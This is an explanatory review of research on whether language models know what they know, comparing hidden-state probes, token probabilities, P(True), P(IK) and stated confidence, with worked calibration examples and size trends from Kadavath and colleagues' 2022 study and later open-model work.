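# What language models know about their own knowledge: internal signals, stated confidence and model size

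## What it means for a model to know what it knows, and how this is measured

In research on large language models, self-knowledge means a model's ability to distinguish the questions it will answer correctly from those it will get wrong. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can produce a fluent answer whether or not it has the fact. For example, *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with the question "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" Suppose a model correctly answers "United Kingdom". To estimate how sure the model was, a researcher can look at the numbers computed inside the network, the probabilities it gave to the words of the answer, or what it writes when asked how sure it is, but these often disagree.

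### Hidden states, token probabilities and words

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation. It has 4,096 or 2,880 entries in the three models that *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) examines. The hidden state at the last token of the Hungerford question can carry information about the whole question before the model produces any of its answer.

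A model's size is its number of parameters, the weights learned during training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions, often guided by human ratings of the model's replies, produces an instruction-tuned model. Two models of equal size can express confidence quite differently if only one has been instruction-tuned.

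After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "United" gets 0.8 and "Kingdom" then gets 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.79, the product of the two. This token-probability confidence is low for long answers because more probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often average the log-probabilities per token, a correction that Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The model also splits probability between synonyms such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", although a grader would accept either. Semantic entropy avoids this second problem by measuring how a model's sampled answers spread over distinct meanings.

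In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They took the probability of "(A)" as P(True), the probability that the answer is correct. This method involves asking the model about the answer, but the result is a token probability, not a statement. A model that puts 0.7 on "(A)" and one that puts 0.99 on it would most likely write the same thing. Kang and colleagues group P(True) with stated confidence as "self-checking", which makes sense if methods are classified by their prompts, but less sense if they are classified by where the number comes from. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* also uses the name P(True) for a yes-or-no prompt that asks whether the model can answer the question, without showing it a proposed answer.

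That second prompt is closer in meaning to P(IK), for "I know", which is the predicted chance, made before the model answers, that it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues usually computed P(IK) with a classification head, an extra output trained for the purpose, so it belongs with the measures based on hidden states. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. P(True) concerns whether a given answer is right, which is a fact about the world, while P(IK) concerns the model. Kadavath and colleagues concede that this distinction is not sharp, since a head could score well by learning which questions are hard in general.

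A model can also express confidence in its text. A prompt can ask for a number, or a reader can infer confidence from words such as "probably" and "I think". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as the numeric and linguistic forms of one method. Both are stated confidence. A model generates the "90%" after its Hungerford answer as it generates any other text, because those tokens were likely continuations, and no step in the computation forces them to match the probability on "United". *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability question by question on eight classification tasks in 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135. On those tasks, the paper calls token probability "internal confidence",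 a usage common in the literature. In the narrower sense, an internal signal is an estimate of correctness or uncertainty that comes from the hidden states and requires an extra tool to obtain.

### How a probe works

A hidden state is a long list of numbers. To extract a confidence estimate from it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts some property, here whether the model's answer will be correct. They ask the model thousands of questions, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position for each, and grade each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. Then they train the probe on those pairs, keeping the model's weights frozen, and test it on questions not used in training.

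The usual classifier is logistic regression, which *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, for each layer, as

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single learned number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any value to between 0 and 1. A hidden state with 4,096 entries therefore needs 4,097 fitted numbers, compared with billions in the model. More elaborate classifiers seem to help little. The same work found that linear probes consistently performed best, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* found that small two-layer networks did no better. Because probes take so little compute to fit, researchers can fit many of them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted one for each combination of layer and token position studied, using 3,000 trials from TriviaQA, a public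 collection of trivia questions, to find where in the network the information is located.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler method. They averaged the hidden states separately for correctly and wrongly answered questions, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. This score has no natural interpretation as a probability, so it can only rank questions.

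### Ten answers, six of them right

Discrimination and calibration are separate skills. Discrimination means giving correct answers higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scale. Calibration means giving confidence levels that match accuracy, so answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Every right answer is paired with every wrong one, which here makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

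The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfect score is zero. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better.

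| Confidence on the ten answers | AUROC | ECE, all in one bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.330 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.95 on the four wrong | 1 | 0.374 | 0.361 |

The constant score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The scores of 0.99 and 0.95 separate every wrong answer from the right ones, but they average 0.974, so a user who read them as probabilities would expect about 97% of the answers to be right when only 60% are.

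The one ranking without a mistake has the worst Brier score in the table because the score measures more than ranking. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a guide from a widely used machine-learning library, warns that the score mixes several things. A standard decomposition splits it into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reduction for discrimination, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall. With six right answers out of ten, the unpredictability term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The flat 0.9 then scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, and the perfect ranking scores 0.361 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.361. The perfect ranking gets the full reduction for discrimination, but its penalty for calling wrong answers 95% certain is larger.

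Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because rescaling confidence scores can improve calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged if it preserves their order. If a model gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, relabelling those scores as 1 and 0 makes them perfect on every measure. If it gives 0.9 to every answer and 60% are correct, the best relabelling can do is change every score to 0.6, which still doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence had a higher ECE than rescaled token probabilities (0.16–0.27 against 0.03–0.11) and a lower AUROC (0.53–0.60 against 0.63–0.75). The AUROC result matters more, because a similar rescaling of stated confidence might have reduced its ECE but would not have raised its AUROC.

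Conversely, a model's stated confidence can rank its forecasts about as well as a probe does but be less well calibrated. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The probe and the stated confidence had similar AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. Forecasts the model made with a stated confidence of 0.75 came true only 44% of the time.

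ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while the reliability chart in Sarfati and colleagues uses ten bins of equal width. With ten equal-count bins, each of the ten answers above would be alone in its bin, and the flat 0.6 would score 0.48 instead of 0. This problem is much smaller with thousands of answers, but a small difference in ECE between two papers that use different bins probably means nothing.

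### Why a probe's percentages come out right

A probe's good calibration is less impressive than it looks, because training rewards it. Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise the log loss, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when p equals the true probability. Part of the effect follows from the derivative of the total loss with respect to b, which is the sum of (p − y) over the training answers. The derivative is zero at the minimum, so the fitted probabilities must add up to the number of right answers. On the ten answers they would have to sum to 6, so the fit could not give every answer 0.9, which would sum to 9.

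scikit-learn calls this the balance property and ties it to fits without a penalty on large weights. It fixes only the average. For the percentages to hold at every level of confidence, the log-odds of a correct answer must also be roughly linear in the hidden state, and the training set must be large enough. "Large enough" is a real condition here. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved, for idealised Gaussian data, that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident even when its assumptions hold, by an amount that grows roughly with the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. With 4,096 inputs and 10,000 graded answers that ratio is about 0.4, which is not small. A penalty on large weights generally helps, but in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*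 (2022) a growing penalty carries the classifier from overconfidence through to underconfidence, so someone has to tune it.

So calibration takes almost no extra work, but only on questions like those in the training set. In Sarfati and colleagues' study, the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed in theme and format from the training questions. The ECE of the model's stated confidence also rose, to 0.178.

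Stated confidence usually isn't fitted this way. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text, in which "I'm 90% sure" reflects what the writer knew. Later training may reward correct answers, but Sarfati and colleagues point out that a plain right-or-wrong reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. Zhang and colleagues found that the average ECE for stated confidence was 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in instruction-tuned ones, so later training seems, if anything, to worsen calibration.

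Developers can also fit a model's stated confidence to graded answers. They can train the model to reduce the squared error between its stated number and the correctness of its answer, which, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, applies a proper scoring rule to confidence expressed in language. Or they can fit a correction curve to its statements afterwards, without changing the model. So when a paper compares a probe's ECE with the ECE of raw statements, part of the difference arises because only the probe was fitted to graded answers. Comparing AUROC is fairer, but not entirely fair, because the probe's direction also comes from graded answers.

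### The question of size

Larger models generally get more answers right, but that doesn't mean they are better at identifying the ones they get wrong. The question is whether, as models grow, their hidden states improve as a signal of wrong answers faster than their stated confidence does.

The quantity to track is the internal-stated gap, which is the score of the internal signal minus the score of stated confidence, on the same model, questions and metric. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.758 for the probe and 0.643 for stated confidence, a gap of 0.115. Determining how the gap changes as models grow requires measuring it at several model sizes and choosing how to compare rates of improvement on a scale that stops at 1.

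The choice of metric can also make self-knowledge appear to improve with model size when it hasn't. A model that writes "90%" after every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.33. A larger version that also writes "90%" after every answer but is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09. Self-knowledge appears much better on both measures, but the AUROC is 0.5 for both models because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

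How the gap between internal signals and stated confidence changes with model size matters mostly because people have different levels of access to models. Anyone who can prompt a model can ask how sure it is. Token probabilities are available only where a provider exposes them, and hidden states, in practice, only to someone who runs the model's weights. Kang and colleagues call these settings black-box, gray-box and white-box. Many deployed systems provide only text. If internal signals improve faster than stated confidence as models grow, reading them becomes more useful, and people who see only the text miss more of the available warning that an answer may be wrong. If stated confidence keeps pace or catches up, asking may become enough, and it would be hard to justify grading thousands of answers to fit a new probe for every model.

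## Four sizes of one model family in Anthropic's 2022 experiments

The question about size goes back to a July 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) credits that paper with introducing the idea of training a model to predict whether it knows an answer. The experiments used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained each on 850 billion tokens, using the same architecture and training setup. This makes them a fairly clean test of size, because models from different developers also differ in their data and later tuning. But the experiments can't separate the effect of size from that of ability, because the bigger models also answered more questions correctly. The paper plots its size trends as curves, so their direction is clearer than their magnitude.

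### Choosing among lettered options

The first measurements treat the probability the model gives to each answer letter as the next token as its confidence in that answer. For example, the model is given a question about who the first US president was, the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and then "Answer:". Without the list, the model would split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. On BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, calibration was worse in the default format, where the model has to write out its chosen option in full.

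When answer options were lettered, larger models had lower calibration error on BIG Bench in almost all cases, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered it further. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks. This is slight evidence against the idea that larger models look better calibrated only because they are right more often, although it compares tasks rather than model sizes.

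Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran a similar comparison on Pythia, a family of eight open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, ECE fell steadily with size even though accuracy stayed close to guessing throughout. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. But the larger models' confidence also shrank into a lower, narrower range, which could explain the drop in ECE. A model that guesses among four options and gives every guess 25% confidence has an ECE of about zero, but a constant score can't pick out the wrong answers. Calibration also improved steadily with size in three other open families, LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, while the original LLaMA had exceptions.

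Kadavath and colleagues found another weakness of lettered options when they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration on MMLU both dropped sharply. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help. A model can do well in the ordinary format just by comparing the listed options, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is right. Later models had the same trouble when *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct option with "none of the above". Every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of at most 48.5%, and GPT-4o still failed more than 31% of the time.

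Kadavath and colleagues then removed the list of options, showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. Half of the proposed answers were correct, and half were wrong options picked at random, which are often easy to reject. The 52B model was well calibrated on this task, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. P(True) uses the same format.

### A temperature of 2.5

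The four models were base models. In a side experiment, the same team tested models further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies people prefer. These models' probabilities were badly miscalibrated. The team corrected this by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. At 2.5, a 99-to-1 split between two options becomes about 86 to 14.

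That temperature largely fixed calibration on three different evaluations. With two options, changing the temperature can't change how answers rank by confidence, so its success suggests that RLHF had mainly made the models overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause problems that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

Later work mostly fits this account. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) tested 14 chat models on five question sets and reached the conclusion in its title. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed calibration in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and that subsequent RLHF made it no worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notably poor calibration in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters after preference training. The models were chosen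 partly for their poor calibration, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

### Asking the model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues next applied P(True) to the model's own answers. They used five tasks: TriviaQA; LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage; arithmetic; GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems; and HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs and tests them. Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging options from a test, because it tends to produce answers that it would also rate as plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often near 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration more than the ranking.

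Showing the model more of its own attempts helped further. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them all, and asked the model whether a particular one was correct. In their example, which asks for the third US president, the list is James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model has to judge Monroe. The gains were significant on short-answer tasks but smaller on code and worked maths solutions. Some of the gain may come simply from agreement among the answers, since Jefferson appears twice in the list and Monroe once.

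Kadavath and colleagues found that each model was substantially more accurate on the answers to which it gave a P(True) above 0.5 than it was overall, and that the difference grew with model size. They took this as a sign that self-evaluation improves relative to the ability to answer.

That measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference depends on how often the model is right. Suppose two models both give a P(True) above 0.5 to 80% of their correct answers and 30% of their wrong ones, so they are equally good at telling them apart. If the smaller model is right 5% of the time, its accuracy among the accepted answers is about 12%, a gain of 7 percentage points. If the larger one is right 40% of the time, its accuracy among them is 64%, a gain of 24 points. The AUROC doesn't depend on how often the model is right, and it also rose with size when models judged their own answers,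 so the claim doesn't rest on the accuracy comparison alone.

The Brier score, where lower is better, misleads in the opposite direction. It did not fall with size on code, but this is very little evidence about self-knowledge, because the small models got almost everything wrong. The curves for arithmetic and GSM8K also look unpromising, and the same problem affects them. A model that is right 1% of the time and always gives a P(True) of zero has a Brier score of 0.01, while one that is right half the time and always gives 0.5 scores 0.25, even though neither can tell a good program from a bad one.

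One signal, the entropy of a model's answers, did get worse with size. Kadavath and colleagues also drew 200 answers to each question to estimate this entropy, expecting a model that knows the answer to keep repeating it. On HumanEval, the AUROC of this measure fell as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different working programs, and that variety raised the entropy just as uncertainty would.

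### P(True) in open models

In open model families, P(True) has improved with size in some tests and not in others. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models under four conditions, arranged by increasing "answer mixture". In the least mixed condition, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.782 at 14 billion parameters, 0.790 at 32 billion and 0.813 at 72 billion. In the most mixed condition, the AUROCs were 0.751, 0.770 and 0.763, so the largest model had no clear advantage.

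The improvement can be much bigger at smaller sizes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.765 to 0.886. The AUROC stayed at about 0.56 for confidence based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and rose only from 0.693 to 0.753 for confidence based on the sum. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, P(True) rose from 0.548 to 0.667, but at 7 billion parameters the summed log-probability had a higher AUROC, 0.742.

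An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the same experiment had a P(True) AUROC of 0.463 on ARC-Challenge, slightly worse than chance. Phalod takes this as evidence against the simple view that more parameters bring better self-checking. The evidence may be weaker than Phalod suggests, because the model answered only 27.8% of the questions correctly, roughly what guessing among four options gives, so perhaps the test format didn't suit it.

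The results for questions about tables are harder to explain away. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) in three models. For Google's Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while stated confidence reached 0.812. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) makes a more positive claim in its title and includes models as small as 3 billion parameters, but accuracy fell steadily as models got smaller. Its five models come from several developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

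Kadavath and colleagues link their P(True) results to the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studied how much models could gain by checking their own output. Almost no checking method helped small models such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, even though they got a fair number of answers right. In larger models, the relative gain grew with pretraining computation, but only for some methods. Checks that let the model reason first were more consistent than multiple-choice checks, which sometimes failed even at 32 billion parameters.

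Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to models from four open families at two sizes each. At both sizes, models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. This suggests that models are better at checking a fact than producing it partly because they are still learning it, and a bigger model may pass through this stage sooner. After the researchers retrained the models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A model could therefore give a high P(True) to an outdated answer.

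### Training a model to predict P(IK)

P(IK) required more work because a base model has no ready-made output for it. Kadavath and colleagues started with TriviaQA. They prompted the model with ten solved trivia questions followed by a new one, sampled 30 answers, and graded each by comparing its text with the accepted answers. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training set 30 times, with 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

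The repeated copies work as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. For this question the total log loss is

L(p) = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

Its derivative is −20/p + 10/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 2/3, the share of answers that were right. The head therefore learns to predict how often the model will answer correctly, and doesn't have to treat each question as either known or unknown. However, a model can answer correctly without relying on knowledge. The paper credits the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a model picking numbers at random from that range would get right about 75% of the time.

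P(IK) comes from an extra output called a value head, which gives one number at the last token of the question. The researchers then fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, at a third of the original learning rate. This makes P(IK) more than a probe, because fine-tuning can change the hidden states to make the prediction easier. A good P(IK) score therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than its original hidden states made available. Fine-tuning also complicates the size trend, since larger models might benefit more from it.

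Later studies of open models have often pursued the same goal without fine-tuning. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) leaves the model frozen and trains a three-layer network on hidden states from its 24th layer to predict whether the answer will be truthful.

### Ranking transfers better than calibration

On new trivia questions, the 52B model's P(IK) was very well calibrated, and the smallest models had a higher calibration error. In the harder test, the models were trained on trivia alone and then asked about other tasks. The table gives the AUROC and the Brier score for the 52B model. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of its samples. The Python task here consists of functions taken from GitHub.

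| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

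Arithmetic is the clearest case in which P(IK)'s ranking transferred to a new subject but its calibration didn't. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928. Adding arithmetic to the training raised the AUROC by only 0.059 but cut the Brier score, which measures error in the predicted probabilities, by more than three-quarters.

On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. The ranking was also poor, at 0.606. Including LAMBADA in training fixed both the percentages and the ranking. GSM8K stayed out of training in both cases. Training on more kinds of task improved the ranking there from 0.624 to 0.752, but P(IK) went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores are weak evidence, because the model failed most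 of the questions and low predictions therefore score well almost automatically.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained P(IK) on trivia at each of the four sizes. AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python generally rose with size, and calibration tended to improve too, with the clear exception of LAMBADA. They tested GSM8K only at 52B because it was too hard for the smaller models. This rise in transfer is the paper's most relevant size trend for internal signals, subject to the reservation about fine-tuning.

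A frozen-model version of P(IK) shows a similar split between ranking and calibration. In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) used it to decide whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama should answer a question or pass it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They trained the predictor on MMLU and tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It kept only 21 of 448 questions for the smaller model, which got 14 of them (67%) right. The smaller model's accuracy on the whole set was 32%, so the predictor did pick out easier questions, though 21 is a small sample. But the smaller model could have answered about 129 of the others correctly, so the predictor sent far too many questions to the larger model.

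P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although it was trained on questions alone. A Wikipedia article raised the score on the rodeo question from 18% to 78%, and relevant articles raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On GSM8K, P(IK) rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution. Flawed solutions produced lower scores than correct ones, although they still partly misled the model. Hints taken from other problems reduced P(IK), so it was not just responding to extra text. These results don't show whether P(IK) tracks what a particular model knows or which questions are hard in general. A test with two differently trained 12B models found only a small model-specific effect.

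### The version in words

Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state P(IK) in words. They trained it to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. They hoped that a few worked examples would then help it on unfamiliar tasks. They saw no major gains in early experiments, so they continued with the value head, but wrote that the verbal approach would be worth revisiting.

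As a result, the study reports results by model size for token probabilities, P(True) and P(IK), but not for stated confidence. It therefore can't show whether the gap between internal signals and stated confidence grows with model size. The paper gives no scores for the abandoned attempt, so the attempt isn't evidence that models are bad at stating confidence. Later researchers studied confidence expressed in words as a separate topic.

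*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) tested a coarser kind of statement at three model sizes. It trained the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond their knowledge, and found that the larger models separated known from unknown questions better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because each model's training labels depended on what that model could answer. The larger models therefore trained on a greater share of questions marked as known.

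## Probes that predict success before the model answers

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned their models to produce P(IK). A stricter test leaves the weights unchanged and checks whether the hidden state at the end of a question already separates the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran this test on six open models, using a probe built from little more than two averages.

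### A direction between two averages

The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of each question. Write μ₁ for the average hidden state over the questions a model answered correctly and μ₀ for the average over the rest. The direction is the difference between them,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of a new hidden state h is

score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint of the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is positive on the side of the correct answers.

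Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands. A model answers two questions correctly, with hidden states (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two wrongly, with (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) for the correct answers and (1, 1) for the wrong ones, so w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and m = (2.5, 3). A new question at (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 − 1 × 4)/5 = 0.7. Another at (2, 2) scores (−0.5 × 3 − 1 × 4)/5 = −1.1, so the model is less likely to get the second question right. Subtracting m and dividing by ‖w‖ shift and rescale every score equally, so only the direction of w affects the AUROC.

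This method is cruder than logistic regression because it ignores how much the hidden states vary around their averages. The researchers wanted a crude method because its success would show that correctness lies along a single direction, and the result couldn't be credited to a sophisticated classifier. They concede that a more flexible probe might predict better.

### Six models and six sets of questions

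Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA and used 10,000 held-out trivia questions to choose the best layer for each model. They then tested it on new trivia questions and on five other sets: the country a city belongs to, the birth year of a notable person, the country that won an Olympic gold medal, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K. All the questions are open-ended, so guessing rarely helps. The table gives the probe's AUROC.

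| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
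| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |

The direction learned from trivia also predicts success on questions about cities, birth years and sums, which the probe was not trained on. It usually ranked answers better than the models' stated confidence did, but on trivia a classifier given only the question's text outperformed it for five of the six models. On GSM8K, it was nearly useless for every model.

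Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest and most consistent in the largest model, but their results only partly support this. The 70B model ranks first on trivia and on medals, where its lead of 0.09 over the next model is far larger than the variation between test folds. It ties with a 7B model on cities, ranks fifth of six on birth years and arithmetic, and ranks last on GSM8K. The 32B model does worse on trivia than three of the four small models.

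Averaging each row over the five sets other than GSM8K supports the claim better. The four small models then score between 0.754 and 0.773, the 32B model 0.785 and the 70B model 0.804, so scores rise with size. The increases are small, though. The 32B model leads the best 7B model by 0.012, which is less than the 0.019 range among the four small models, even though those are nearly equal in size.

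The models also differ in more than size. The 8B Llama is a base model, while the 70B Llama is an instruction-tuned model from a later release, so even comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of size. DeepSeek trained the 32B model to reason at length, but in this study it had to answer immediately. The researchers acknowledge that they had the computing power for only one 70B model, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

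When the researchers trained a direction on each set in turn and tested it on all the others, directions from the largest model, the 70B, worked across the most pairs of sets. The directions from the smaller sets were generally nearly at right angles to each other, except for cities and birth years, so a probe trained on one narrow subject probably learns much that is specific to that subject.

Probes on the larger models also needed fewer training examples. Across the models, 160 graded questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 2,560 examples leave a quarter of the noise that 160 do. A probe can tolerate more noise when the questions a model answers correctly lie further from those it answers incorrectly, which would explain why larger models need fewer examples. A larger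 model's probe may still be no better once it has enough examples.

### Which layer to read

In every model the AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle. The best layer was 14 of 32 in the 8B Llama, 16 of 32 in Mistral, 44 of 64 in the DeepSeek model and 76 of 80 in the 70B Llama. That last figure means little, because once the curve is flat a tiny difference decides which layer scores highest.

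The choice of layer matters more when the probe is tested on a new subject. The 70B model's trivia probe scored 0.835 on arithmetic at layer 76 but 0.979 at layer 32. On GSM8K, the same change raised its score from 0.499 to 0.625. These better layers were chosen using the test results, so the scores are somewhat inflated. Still, when each model is read at its best layer for arithmetic, the 70B model ranks first and the 32B model second, at 0.963. Part of the reason for the 70B model's poor results in the table therefore seems to be that it was read at a layer that suited trivia.

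### Where "I don't know" falls

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompts called for an answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted those replies as wrong, so the questions that drew them should fall on the negative side of the direction. They fall even further out than the questions the model answered incorrectly. This suggests that the direction reflects something like confidence, and that a model replies "I don't know" only when that confidence is very low. The evidence is partly circular, because the "I don't know" questions helped to set μ₀ and may have pulled it towards themselves.

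The highest-scoring answers from Mistral 7B fit the same interpretation. Among the correct answers, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The model evidently had information about Milne but got one digit wrong, and a probe that reads only the question is unlikely to catch that kind of error.

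### Problems that take working out

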